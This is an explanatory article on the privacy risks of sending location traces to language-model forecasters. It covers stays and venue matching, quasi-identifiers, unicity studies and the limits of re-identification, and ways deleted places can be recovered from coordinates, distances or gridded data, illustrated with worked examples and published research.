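# Location data in language-model prompts: privacy risks and the effect of removing venue IDs and other identifiers

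## Location traces, identifiers and forecasting prompts

A location trace is the time-ordered record of the places one person or device has been. Mobile operators, app makers and advertising firms collect millions of traces, and researchers use them to study traffic, epidemics and inequality between neighbourhoods. A newer use is forecasting with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The forecaster puts a person's recent movements into a prompt (the text sent to the model) and asks where that person will go next. The prompt goes to the company that runs the model. Before sending it, the forecaster can remove the user's ID, the venue codes, the coordinates or the exact times. How much this protects the person depends on what remains in the prompt and who can read it.

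### Where traces come from

Most location traces are by-products of something else, such as phone billing, according to *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science* (2024). Mobile networks are the most widely used source, according to *pySpainMobility* by Beneduce, Gullón Muñoz-Repiso and colleagues (2025). An operator's call records contain the time of each call or text message and the tower that handled it, but no locations in between. Mobile internet use leaves a denser record. GPS positions, which apps collect through built-in third-party code, are far more accurate in space and time. Check-ins, where a user announces a visit on a service such as Foursquare, are sporadic, but each one identifies the venue.

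Sources of location data vary widely in precision. According to earlier measurements collected in *POIFormer* (Saxena, Alkhadra and colleagues, 2025), cell-tower positioning is typically off by about 245 metres in a dense city and 626 metres in the countryside, Wi-Fi by 10 to 20 metres in cities, and a modern phone's GPS by 7 to 13 metres outdoors and about 20 metres indoors or between tall buildings.

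Location data also spreads through advertising. When an app has advertising space to fill, an exchange sends a "bid request" to firms that might buy it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the data broker Mobilewalla over its use of these requests. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024), a request contained the phone's advertising ID, a timestamp and, if the owner had location sharing switched on, a precise position. Mobilewalla kept this data even from auctions it did not win. The FTC's order covers only data that locates someone to within 1,850 feet (about 560 metres), but a cell-tower fix in a dense city can be that precise.

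### From points to stays to venues

A raw GPS trace is a long list of latitudes, longitudes and times. Forecasters usually reduce it to stays, which are single visits with a place, a start time and usually a duration. The standard method sets a maximum distance and a minimum time. If the phone remains within that distance for at least that long, the software merges the points into one stay.

Researchers set the time and distance thresholds for a stay differently. *Mobility-Embedded POIs* (2026) defines a stay as at least 5 minutes within 100 metres, while *IBAD* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual movements, requires at least 30 minutes within 200 metres. A twenty-minute stop at a pharmacy would count as a stay under the first definition but not the second. How much a trace discloses therefore depends partly on thresholds chosen before anyone considers removing identifiers.

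Merging location records into stays greatly reduces the amount of data. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) used phone-app data for the Chinese city of Shenzhen, with roughly 72.6 million location records a day. They merged consecutive points within 150 metres of an anchor point. For a sample of 5,000 residents over one week, this produced 330,342 stays, or between nine and ten per person per day.

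The next step matches each stay to a venue, or "point of interest". The simplest rule picks the nearest venue in a place database, as long as it lies within a cut-off distance. Wang and colleagues used a cut-off of 50 metres and matched 90.8% of stays, with a median distance of 9.7 metres between stay and venue. Because the GPS error of 7 to 13 metres is about as large as that median distance, the nearest venue may well be next door to the one the person actually entered.

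Saxena and colleagues point out that a dense city centre can have more than 50 venues within 100 metres. They give the example of a café on a Los Angeles campus, where a dining hall and a clothes shop are well within the margin of error. Matching a location to the nearest venue works reasonably well for a large, isolated store but badly where venues are this close together. Better methods also weigh the time of day, the length of the stay and the person's other visits.

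A stay that is matched to a place gets a venue ID, the place database's code for that place, which anyone with the database can look up. The match is a guess, so someone who had coffee next door to a clinic may be recorded as a patient, and later readers can't easily notice the error. The pipeline in *Mobility-Embedded POIs* labels unmatched stays "unknown", while Wang and colleagues gave them the code of a grid square, which still points to a location for anyone who knows the grid.

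### Identifiers, and two separate harms

A direct identifier is a field that identifies a person or device by itself, such as a phone number or the advertising ID in a bid request. Brokers have held both kinds alongside records of people's movements. In a case against another broker, Kochava, the FTC alleged that the company had linked people's names, home addresses and phone numbers to precise location data, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026).

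A quasi-identifier can't identify a person by itself but can in combination with others. Date of birth, sex and postcode are the standard example. After direct identifiers are removed from a location trace, almost everything left is a quasi-identifier, including where someone works, when they arrive and which pool they swim in.

Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with codes but keeps each person's records linked together. If a phone number becomes "user 48213" on every row, all of that user's visits still form one trace. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, distinguishes this from anonymisation on its page *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation*. Pseudonymisation weakens the link to a person without aiming to remove it completely, whereas anonymisation makes the data unlinkable to anyone.

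Re-identification means linking a record without a name to a particular person. To do this, an attacker matches the trace against auxiliary data, which is outside information such as a staff list, a race result or a dated photograph. In the classic case, from the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for 20 dollars and used it as auxiliary data. She matched it to the hospital records on three quasi-identifiers, postcode, birth date and sex, and found the record of the state's governor.

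Garfinkel, Near and colleagues (2023), in *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, write that for decades people thought removing identifying information was enough, but that research since the mid-1990s has shown that it is not. They add that journalists, activists and malicious actors have since used re-identification on location data that was for sale. The older belief persists in *The Moving Target of Urban Equity* (2026), a study of the Chinese city of Hefei that uses metre-level GPS records of about 5.38 million app users over two months. The study says the data held no personal identifiers, "ensuring that individual users could not be re-identified". The absence of personal identifiers does not ensure this, because two months of metre-level positions consist of quasi-identifiers, and a handful of them can single out one person (a risk measured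 by unicity). The study goes on to work with aggregates, which limits what a reader of its results can learn but not what someone holding the records can learn.

Attribute inference means working out a private fact about a person, such as their illness, income or faith, whether or not anyone learns their name. For example, the FTC says Mobilewalla sorted advertising IDs into "audience segments" based on the places the phones had visited, including segments for pregnant women and for Hispanic churchgoers.

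Re-identification and attribute inference can each happen without the other. A firm that sends adverts for baby clothes to a phone because of its visits to a maternity clinic has acted on private information without needing a name. An employer who recognises a worker's trace by its commute may learn nothing new if the trace shows only that commute. The harm in that case is that the employer can link every further stay in the trace to the worker.

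Protecting against one of these risks does not necessarily protect against the others. Suppose twenty people share the same stripped record, and an acquaintance knows that Anna is one of them. Nobody can tell which record is Anna's, but if the record includes a clinic, the acquaintance now knows that Anna went to a clinic, because all twenty people did. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a version for public consultation, cover these risks under three separate criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference.

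### The forecasting task and its prompt

Next-location prediction means forecasting the next place a person will visit from their past stays. Conventional systems learn from large numbers of traces in one city and tend to transfer poorly to another. According to Gao and Wu (2026) in *LLMs for Human Mobility*, language models are appealing because they can use the meaning of a place, such as whether people go there to work, eat or exercise, as well as its code or coordinates. A model trained on a lot of text about gyms and offices can apply that knowledge in a city with no traces in its training data.

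In a test by Wang and colleagues, the model receives a person's stays from previous days, the current day's stays up to 14:00, and the person's location at that time. It then ranks 100 candidate places, consisting of the place where the person next stopped for at least ten minutes and 99 decoys.

In *A Comparative Study of Demonstration Selection*, Nishida, Kawarada and colleagues (2026) write a check-in as (*u*, *p*, *c*, *t*, **g**), which stands for the user, the place, its category, the time and the coordinates. A prompt is mostly a list of such records or parts of them. The example below is an invented prompt for an office worker, with more fields than published designs usually have. The capitals on the left mark its parts, and the line after HISTORY names the fields in each stay.

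```
TASK        Predict the next place this person will visit.
USER ID     48213
HISTORY     start, day, duration, venue ID, category, coordinates
            08:41, Mon, 8 h 50 min, 71902, Office, 40.0310, -40.0122
            18:05, Mon, 55 min,     66034, Gym,    40.0287, -40.0168
            08:44, Tue, 8 h 35 min, 71902, Office, 40.0310, -40.0122
NOW         17:20, Tue, leaving 71902
CANDIDATES  66034, Gym, 0.5 km
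            50518, Supermarket, 0.2 km
            (and so on)
OUTPUT      Rank the candidates, most likely first.
```

The number 71902 could be a venue ID or a place label, which look identical in a prompt. A venue ID comes from a place database, and anyone with that database can use it to find the street address. A place label is a number the forecaster made up and reuses each time the person returns, so no outside table can decode it. The model can use either one to detect repeat visits to the same place.

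### One week in four versions

A single invented person will serve as the example from here on. This person works at a school from Monday to Friday, swims on Tuesday evening, visits a clinic on Thursday at 17:30 and goes to church on Sunday. The table renders that week in four versions. (The coordinates lie in the middle of the Atlantic, so that they point to nobody's real school.)

| Stay | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
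|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | V2071; 40.0131, −40.0207; Mon–Fri 07:50–16:10 | 40.0131, −40.0207; Mon–Fri 07:50–16:10 | P1, school; Mon–Fri 07:50–16:10 | Education; morning (five times) |
| Swim | V3318; 40.0214, −40.0139; Tue 18:35–19:40 | 40.0214, −40.0139; Tue 18:35–19:40 | P2, swimming pool; Tue 18:35–19:40 | Leisure; evening |
| Clinic | V0946; 40.0098, −40.0311; Thu 17:30–18:05 | 40.0098, −40.0311; Thu 17:30–18:05 | P3, clinic; Thu 17:30–18:05 | Health; evening |
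| Church | V1560; 40.0176, −40.0258; Sun 10:00–11:20 | 40.0176, −40.0258; Sun 10:00–11:20 | P4, church; Sun 10:00–11:20 | Community; morning |

Version A has venue IDs, coordinates and exact times. Version B is the same as A but without the venue IDs. Version C also drops the coordinates and replaces the venue IDs with place labels and fine-grained categories, but keeps the exact times. Version D has only broad categories and parts of the day.

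No version contains a name, phone number or user ID, but each lists the stays together, so a reader knows they belong to the same person. The table leaves out nights at home, which a phone would also record. This information is sensitive enough that the FTC's proposed order would bar Mobilewalla from selling or disclosing data that could reveal where a person lives.

Version B removes the clinic's code but keeps a point on or near its door, since four decimal places of latitude give a position to about 11 metres. Version C hides which clinic it was but still shows that it was a clinic. In version D, "community" hides the church fairly well, but "health" still reveals roughly what Thursday's visit was for. Version D also omits the weekdays but keeps the visits in order: two education mornings, a leisure evening, two more education mornings and a health evening. Anyone who assumes that the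 working week starts on Monday can work out that the health visit was on Thursday.

### Who may see the data

Five parties may come to hold the week above, or something derived from it.

- The app's operator collects the trace. It often has an email address or phone number for the account as well.
- The forecaster turns the trace into a prompt. This may be the same company as the app's operator, a customer of a data broker or a university team.
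- The model provider runs the language model and receives the prompt.
- Someone obtains the provider's or the forecaster's logs, whether by breaking in, by working there or through a court order.
- Someone queries a model that a company has trained on those logs. This person never sees a log, only the model's answers.

Removing an identifier hinders only the parties that get the data after the removal and cannot restore what is missing from the remaining fields or from auxiliary data. If the forecaster deletes the venue IDs before sending the prompt, the app's operator still has them. If the provider deletes them from its logs a month later, it has already received them. A colleague who knows that the person left work early on Thursday may be able to fill in a deleted field when a stranger with a stolen log could not.

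The European Data Protection Board similarly holds that the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Its separate guidance on pseudonymisation, as summarised in ECRIN's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation*, uses the term "pseudonymisation domain" for the people, systems and organisations that should be unable to re-identify anyone. Someone who removes identifiers from a prompt cannot tell whether the removal worked unless they have decided who belongs in that domain.

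In the Shenzhen experiment, removing identifiers protected people's data from some parties but not others. A data company supplied the traces under coded device identifiers, and the research team worked with coordinates, including those of each person's home and workplace. Wang and colleagues removed the device codes, the coordinates and the home and work locations before sending anything to the GPT and Claude models. They kept labels, categories, relative distances and visit times, and in some prompts they added age band, gender, occupation and income level. The removal made it harder for the model providers, or anyone who obtained their logs, to identify people, but not for the team, which still had the coordinates. The protection against someone querying a trained model was mainly contractual, since the providers' terms ruled out training on the submitted data.

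## Why a trace without a name can still single out one person

The school worker's week in version A contains no name or user ID, but every place and time is intact. Suppose a member of the same swimming club obtains a log of a million such weeks. She knows that the person was in the pool on Tuesday at 18:35 and works at a certain school, so she keeps only the weeks that include both stays. If only one week remains, she has found the person and can also see the visits to the clinic and the church. Removing the name does not hinder this search, because its success depends on how many other people were in the same places at the same times.

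### Unicity, worked by hand

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, define unicity as the fraction of traces that are unique given *p* randomly chosen points. A point is a place together with a time. To test one person, a researcher picks *p* points from that person's trace and counts the traces in the dataset that contain all of them. If the count is one, the points single that person out. For a dataset of *N* people, unicity is

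$$\varepsilon_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i(p)$$

where $u_i(p)$ is the share of all possible sets of *p* points from person *i*'s trace that fit nobody else.

Here is an invented dataset of five people with three points each. The last column counts the pairs of points that fit only that person.

| Person | 08:00 | 12:00 | 18:00 | Unique pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School | Café | Pool | 0 of 3 |
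| 2 | School | Café | Market | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | School | Park | Pool | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | Office | Café | Pool | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | Office | Park | Market | 3 of 3 |

With one point, unicity is 0, because every point in the table belongs to at least two people. With two points, 9 of the 15 pairs are unique, so unicity is 0.6. For example, only person 2 was at the school at 08:00 and the market at 18:00, while persons 1 and 2 both have the school and café points. With three points, unicity is 1, so any three points from a person's trace single them out, even though nobody in this dataset goes anywhere unusual.

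If the school and the office are in the same grid square and the dataset records only the square, the traces of persons 1 and 4 become identical. Unicity falls to 0.2 with two points and 0.6 with three.

Real traces contain too many combinations of points to check them all. A trace of 62 points, about the average in a set of Shanghai phone records discussed below, contains 557,845 different sets of four. Researchers therefore estimate unicity by sampling. They draw *p* random points from every trace, or from a few thousand of the traces, and report the share of draws that fit only one person. In the toy dataset, a single draw of two points per person could give an estimate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, but with thousands of people this random variation averages out.

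### Four points among 1.5 million people

*Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, made this measurement famous. The study used 15 months of data from 1.5 million people. Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them, according to *The Privacy Bounds of Human Mobility*, a summary from the MIT Media Lab, the lab behind the study. Two points were enough for about half, according to *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing*, a survey by Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues (2019).

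A rough calculation shows why so few points suffice. Suppose that one person in a hundred shares any given point, and that sharing one point doesn't make someone more likely to share another. Then only one person in 100 million shares all four, and a group of 1.5 million would contain, on average, 0.015 such people. Real points are not independent, since colleagues who share an office often share a lunch place too. The number of matches therefore falls more slowly than in this calculation, but each extra point still leaves only a fraction of the people who matched the earlier ones.

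The result holds for other kinds of data, though the numbers vary. In a later study by de Montjoye's group, four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million credit-card users over three months. Fiore and colleagues add that women were 1.2 times as easy to single out as men, and people with high incomes 1.7 times as easy as those with low incomes, possibly because they visited a wider variety of shops. GPS is more revealing still. Rossi, Walker and Musolesi (2015), in *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data*, found that a single point was already unique 89.5% of the time in GeoLife, a collection of GPS traces from Beijing. GeoLife has only 182 users, however, and it is easy to be unique in a crowd that small. In a much larger release, of 100,000 traces from Japan, a few observations were still often enough to pick out one user or a small group, according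 to Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*

Phone records from Shenzhen gave lower figures. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015), four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and adding more points never raised the share much above 80%. Only 37% of Shenzhen's subscribers called often, compared with 80% in the American data, and people who make few calls leave few points to match.

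Making places and times less precise reduces the risk of singling someone out but doesn't remove it. *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a week of phone-network records from 2,161,500 people in Shanghai. Even with times given to the hour and locations to 1 km squares, five points singled out over 75% of them. Widening the time slots from half an hour to four hours lowered unicity, the share of people singled out, by 20%. Widening the squares from 250 metres to 1 km lowered it by 26%.

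The first change makes the times eight times coarser, and the second makes each square sixteen times larger. Both results roughly fit one formula:

$$\text{unicity after coarsening} \approx \text{unicity before} \times c^{-0.1}$$

where *c* is the factor by which the time slot or the area grew. For *c* = 8 the formula gives a fall of 19%, and for *c* = 16 a fall of 24%. If the same rule held further out, halving unicity would take squares or time slots about a thousand times larger. Two measurements can't establish a law, and the rule must fail once the squares are as large as the city. But they do suggest that rounding times to the hour, or coordinates to the neighbourhood, buys little protection for traces of this length.

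### Home and work

A neighbour or colleague is much more likely to know where someone lives and works than where they were at 15:00 on a random Wednesday, so random points are a poor model of what people know about each other. Home and work also appear most often in a forecasting prompt, because people return to them every day.

Golle and Partridge (2009), in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, counted how many American workers share each combination of home area and work area. The workers who share a combination are called its anonymity set. The data covered 103,289,243 workers in 42 states. The US Census Bureau had generated these synthetic records from real employment data, using a method meant to preserve the pattern of who lives and works where. A census block is often a single city block, and a census tract is about as large as a postcode area. The table gives the size of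 the anonymity set for the median worker and for more exposed workers.

| Worker | Home and work known to the block | Known to the tract | Known to the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 21 | 34,980 |
| 10th percentile | 1 | 3 | 446 |
| 5th percentile | 1 | 1 | 92 |
| 1st percentile | 1 | 1 | 6 |

At the level of census blocks, most workers are the only person with their combination of home and work locations. Version B of the example week is far more precise than a census block and leaves out only the nights at home. At the level of tracts, 5% of workers are the only person with their combination, and 24.2% share it with at most four others. Of the three levels, only the county is coarse enough to hide most people well.

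A person's home or work location is much less identifying on its own than the two are together, because few people share the same combination. The combination is especially rare among commuters who live in one area and work in another. At the census tract level, this describes 94.1% of workers.

Zang and Bolot (2011) used American call records to work out each user's most visited locations. The top location alone usually left a large group of candidates. The top two are probably home and work. According to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, someone who had people's home and work addresses could have picked out up to 35% of users from these two locations. This is lower than Golle and Partridge's block-level result, as one would expect, since a phone tower serves a larger area than a city block.

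### Whether a bigger crowd hides people

A large model provider's logs could cover far more people than any of these datasets, and a larger group should include more people with matching traces. In IAPP's *On re identification not really unique in the shopping mall*, Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymising health data, made this argument against the credit-card study. He simulated a population of 22 million and drew a 5% sample of 1.1 million people. When 90% of the people in the sample were unique within it, fewer than 1% of the population were unique overall.

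People can look unique in a sample even when nobody in the population is unique. Suppose everyone in the population has exactly one double. If a 5% sample contains you, it has only a 5% chance of also containing your double, so about 95% of the people in the sample look unique.

Farzanehfar and colleagues tested this reasoning on three months of call records from a million people, which gave the time to the hour and the location to the nearest antenna. They measured unicity in random subsets of different sizes. With three points, it was 0.98 among 100,000 people and 0.93 among a million. With four points, it was still 0.98 among a million.

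They then checked El Emam's method against a known answer. With two points, unicity among 200,000 people was 0.86. His method assumes that everybody in the full million either is unique or has one double. A sample of one in five misses a given double 80% of the time, so if *a* is the share of truly unique people, then

$$a + 0.8\,(1 - a) = 0.86$$

which gives *a* = 0.3. The measured value for the full million was 0.69. Farzanehfar and colleagues also prove that the method always returns the lowest figure that the sample allows. El Emam was right that a figure from a sample does not carry over to a population. His estimate of less than 1%, however, rests on a population of exact pairs, and people's movements don't come in exact pairs.

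For datasets of more than a million people, the evidence is weaker because it comes from a statistical model. The model gives each simulated person ten neighbouring antennas and draws the times and places of their calls from patterns in the real data. It predicts that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. This is probably a little too high, because the model predicts about 99% for 20 million people, more than the 98% measured for one million, and adding people can only lower the share who can be singled out.

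The same paper also gives a more cautious estimate. Farzanehfar and colleagues prove that unicity falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, provided that people's traces are independent of each other. Under that condition, extending the decline seen near one million people in a straight line underestimates unicity in larger datasets. The line reaches 73% at 20 million people and 22% at 60 million. Although 22% is far below 93%, it still means that four points would single out about 13 million people.

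### Joining separate trips back together

Unicity is measured on the assumption that all of a person's points are linked in one trace. A data holder can try to prevent this linking by deleting even the pseudonymous user code, leaving only separate trips. Bicycle-trip datasets are often published this way.

Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, tested whether an attacker could tell which trips belonged to the same person after the user codes were removed. They used 1,186 trips by 74 people in Berlin, mostly students, recorded over two weeks in 2022, and 5,101 trips by 73 people from the Beijing GeoLife data. They kept the user codes only to check the results. Their method, which needs no outside information, joins trips that look like continuations of each other, groups trips that seem to start or end at the same home,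 and then merges groups that share rarely visited places.

The method rarely grouped different people's trips together, but it often split one person's trips across several groups. On a scale where 1 means that every group contains trips from only one person, it scored 0.93 in Berlin and 0.85 in Beijing. On a second scale, where 1 means that all of a person's trips are in the same group, it scored 0.74 in Berlin and 0.51 in Beijing.

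Ströbl and Kapp then considered an attacker who knows four random points from someone's trips and collects every group containing any of them. They measured the attack's success with the F-score, which combines the share of collected trips that belong to the target with the share of the target's trips that the attacker found. The median F-score was 0.72 in Berlin and 0.28 in Beijing. For the most exposed quarter of Berlin users, the attacker recovered 86% of their trips, and 4% of the trips collected belonged to someone else. The corresponding figures in Beijing were 66% and 23%.

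The number of trips a person made did not predict how exposed they were. In Beijing, people who went to places few others visited were more exposed, although this explained only about 14% of the variation in exposure. Cutting 100 to 300 metres off both ends of each trip, as some cycling and fitness apps allow, lowered the median F-score by 0.15 in Berlin but slightly raised it in Beijing.

Ströbl and Kapp argue that these datasets were a hard test because fellow students and co-workers visit many of the same places, and that people in a more varied group might be easier to tell apart. They may be right, but 74 people in a city the size of Berlin are also spread very thinly. The method finds homes by looking for spots where only one trip starts in the morning. There would be few such spots with a million riders, so the results are weak evidence about datasets of that size.

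One person's forecasting prompts would probably be easier to link than bicycle trips, because their histories overlap. Monday's stays appear in both Tuesday's and Wednesday's prompts, with the same places and start times. Anyone who holds both prompts can match them on those stays, even without a user ID.

### The step from unique to identified

The main objection to this research is that a unique record still has no name attached. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015) argue this forcefully in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, a reply to the credit-card study. To attach a name, an attacker needs other data that contains both the name and enough of the same facts. A voter list could provide this for the Massachusetts hospital records. But a location trace contains facts like being in a particular shop on a particular day, and hardly anybody keeps a list of those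 for someone else.

The attacker also has to know that the target is in the dataset. Sánchez and colleagues contrast the card data with a file of nearly four million discharges from all Californian hospitals in 2009. Someone who knows that a neighbour was in one of those hospitals that year can be sure the file includes the neighbour's record. An attacker can't assume this about a dataset from one bank or phone company. If it covers a third of the population, a randomly chosen target is probably missing from it, and the only trace that matches what the attacker knows may belong to someone else.

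A unicity test guarantees an exact match because the researcher draws the "known" points from the target's own trace. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017), by Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues, including de Montjoye, describes this guaranteed match as a fundamental difference from linking two separate datasets, where most records probably have no counterpart.

In the Shanghai study, Wang, Gao and colleagues also obtained locations that the social network Weibo had recorded for 56,683 of the same phone users, along with the true links between the two datasets. Five points singled out over 75% of people in the phone records. But when they ran seven published matching methods on the Weibo data, the best scored only about 20%, on a measure that gives full marks for ranking the right trace first and part marks for ranking it near the top. The task was also easier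 than a real attack because everyone in the Weibo data was known to be in the phone data.

The methods failed largely because the locations in the two sources often didn't match. More than 37% of the Weibo positions were over 2 km from the phone network's position for the same person in the same time slot. The Weibo data also had only about four records per person for the week.

So a unicity of 95% does not mean that a stranger could name 95% of the people in a dataset. Identification is harder than the unicity figures suggest, but it is still possible. Wang, Gao and colleagues designed methods that tolerate such disagreements, and the best of them reached about 40%, according to Fiore and colleagues. More data also helps. Kondor and colleagues compared phone records with transit-card records in Singapore, each covering around three million people, and estimated that they could match about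 8% of users from one week of data and 33% from a month. They had no true links to check these estimates against.

An attacker can sometimes put a name to a trace by matching it with outside data that includes names. Tockar matched gossip-blog reports of celebrities taking New York taxis in 2013 to the city's published taxi records, and learned where the passengers had travelled and how much they tipped. In an earlier experiment, Krumm (2007) correctly named just over 5% of 172 drivers from their GPS traces. Golle and Partridge accept that a unique trace may not lead to a name, but they argue for assuming that it will, because nobody releasing data can know what other datasets an attacker has or will have later. That assumption is sensible for a permanent public release, but it may be too pessimistic for a prompt that a provider deletes after a month.

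Unicity is therefore best read as the risk from someone who already has exact points from the trace and knows that the person is in the dataset. The app's operator meets both conditions because it collected the trace. If it obtained a log of the forecaster's prompts, it could find its own users by looking up a few stays. A colleague who knows that the person uses the app comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. A stranger with a stolen log and some social-media posts would be working under conditions like those of the Weibo test, where the success rate was much lower.

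Unicity can also understate the risk, because an attacker may not need any exact points. Fiore and colleagues describe an experiment by De Mulder and colleagues with phone-tower records from 100 volunteers. The researchers used two months of each person's records to model how that person usually moved between places, then looked for the same habits in another two months of records. They identified the right person about 80% of the time. One hundred people is a small group to search, but the method relied on the same regularity that a forecaster needs, so removing it from a prompt would also make the prompt less useful for prediction.

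## How places are recovered after their identifiers are removed

Version B of the school worker's week omits the clinic's venue ID but keeps its coordinates, so anyone with a place database can look up the location and restore the ID. Removing the coordinates too makes this harder. How much harder depends on whether the record still shows where the places are relative to each other, or only which visits were to the same place.

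### Looking up the nearest venue

Restoring a venue ID from coordinates takes no special technique, because forecasters already match coordinates to venues when they prepare their data. Wang and colleagues matched 90.8% of their Shenzhen stays to a venue this way. If they had then deleted the venue IDs and shared the coordinates, anyone with the same venue catalogue and matching rule could have recovered all the deleted IDs, including those the rule had assigned incorrectly.

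Places are even easier to recover from check-ins, because the coordinates are usually those of the venue rather than the visitor's phone. An attacker then only has to find the venue with exactly those coordinates.

The lookup works badly in towers and shopping centres. Latitude and longitude do not include a floor, so a dentist and a law firm in the same tower can have the same coordinates. Inside a shopping centre, a GPS error of about 20 metres covers several shops. Other fields can narrow the choice. If only one of fifty venues near the point is a pharmacy, a prompt that keeps the category identifies the venue. Averaging the fixes from repeat visits also helps. Five fixes would reduce the error to about 20/√5, or 9 metres, if their errors were independent, but the same walls probably distort the signal in a similar way each time.

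Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the exact venue. If every tenant in a tower is a doctor, the coordinates reveal a medical visit but not which doctor the person saw. Rounding coordinates to two decimal places moves a point by up to about 550 metres north or south, which hides which café someone visited but still reveals a visit to the only hospital in the district.

### Redrawing a map from distances

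A forecaster may remove the coordinates but keep the distances between places, since a model needs some idea of what is nearby. If the record gives the distance between every pair of places, it still contains the shape of the map. Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015), in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, derive this in a few lines. Write $x_i$ for the position of place *i* and $d_{ij}$ for the distance between places *i* and *j*. Then

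$$d_{ij}^2 = |x_i|^2 + |x_j|^2 - 2\,x_i \cdot x_j$$

Now put place 1 at the origin. The length $|x_i|$ is then just $d_{i1}$, which the record contains, so

$$x_i \cdot x_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{i1}^2 + d_{j1}^2 - d_{ij}^2\right)$$

The left-hand side determines the angle between places *i* and *j* as seen from place 1, so the distances fix every length and angle. They don't determine where place 1 is, which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image, because shifting, rotating or reflecting a map doesn't change its distances.

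In the example week, the school is 1.09 km from the pool, 0.96 km from the clinic and 0.66 km from the church. If the school is at (0, 0) and the pool is at (1.09, 0), the clinic, which is 1.95 km from the pool, is at (−0.78, 0.56) or its mirror image, (−0.78, −0.56). This example uses the first. The church is 1.10 km from the pool, so it must be at (0.19, 0.63) or (0.19, −0.63). These points are 0.97 km and 1.54 km from the clinic. The recorded distance is 0.98 km, so the church is at the first point, and the 0.01 km difference comes from rounding.

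The attacker can now search a public map for a school, a pool, a clinic and a church in this arrangement. Suppose a city of 400 square kilometres has 200 schools, 30 pools and 300 clinics, scattered at random, and the attacker accepts errors of up to 20 metres. About four pairs of a school and a pool would be the right distance apart by chance. The probability that any of these pairs also has a clinic in the right spot is below 1%, even before the attacker checks the church. Real venues cluster along main streets, so chance matches would be more common, but checking a few more places would rule most of them out.

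The method can work with inaccurate distances. Dokmanić and colleagues took the train times between five Swiss cities from the railway timetable, treated minutes as distances and computed a layout. Once rotated and scaled, it closely matched the real map, although trains run at different speeds and tracks bend around lakes and mountains. The method can also work when some distances are missing, a case covered by *Euclidean Distance Matrix Completion via Asymmetric Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). A few places with known positions then determine the layout's position, rotation and reflection. *Riemannian Optimization for Distance-Geometric Inverse Kinematics* (2021), a paper on robot arms, uses such "anchors". Someone who knows where a target lives, works and swims could use those three places as anchors, provided they are not in a straight line.

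Wang and colleagues left coordinates out of their prompts but gave each candidate's distance from the person's current location. A single list of distances places each candidate only somewhere on a circle around the person, so it doesn't determine the layout. But in one version of their test, the 99 decoys were the places nearest to the person, each with its category, and an average list contained about 40 different categories. Someone with the same catalogue could compute the same kind of list for every venue in Shenzhen and look for the best fit. A list that detailed probably fits only one spot in the city. If the labels also stay the same between prompts, each new current location adds another set of distances.

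Fitness apps have leaked hidden locations through the distances they publish. Some let users hide the part of a route near their home, but Techzine's *Strava’s user location data is up for grabs* reports that the total distance and the points where the user entered and left the hidden zone stayed public. Subtracting the visible part of the route from the total gives the distance covered inside the zone, and only some starting points fit that distance. Researchers at KU Leuven examined 1.4 million Strava activities and, according to Techzine, traced locations and routes in 85% of cases. *A Run a Day Won’t Keep the Hacker Away* (Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that larger zones weakened the attack and sparser street grids strengthened it.

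### How YJMob100K lost its disguise

A grid of numbered cells also preserves relative positions. YJMob100K (Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset for testing forecasting methods, uses such a grid to hide which city it covers. It contains more than 111 million records from Yahoo Japan's smartphone apps, covering 100,000 people over 75 days. The publishers divided an area of 100 km by 100 km into 500-metre cells, grouped times into half-hours, numbered the days from 0 to 74, and disclosed only that the area was a large metropolitan area in Japan. They also counted the venues of 85 kinds in each cell, but identified the kinds in those counts by number instead of name. New York University's ethics office decided that the data did not fall under the rules for research on human subjects because the dates and coordinates had been removed.

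Pintér (2024), in *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, identified the city in the data as Nagoya. A plot of the number of records in each cell had large empty areas that looked like water. Japan's five largest cities are all near the sea, but after Pintér turned the plot around and flipped it, only Nagoya's bays had the right shape. To find the exact position, Pintér reduced the plot to black and white and slid it across a map of the coastline to find where the two matched. The match was good only after a 10% stretch in one direction and a 10% squeeze in the other.

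Pintér then checked the result against the census, taking each person's most frequent night-time cell as their home. The number of homes per municipality had a correlation of 0.89 with the census population, compared with 0.75 without the stretch. The method still identified the city with larger cells, 4 km wide. It also located data from Toronto, London, Helsinki and Dallas–Fort Worth, although in each case Pintér searched only a limited area around the known city.

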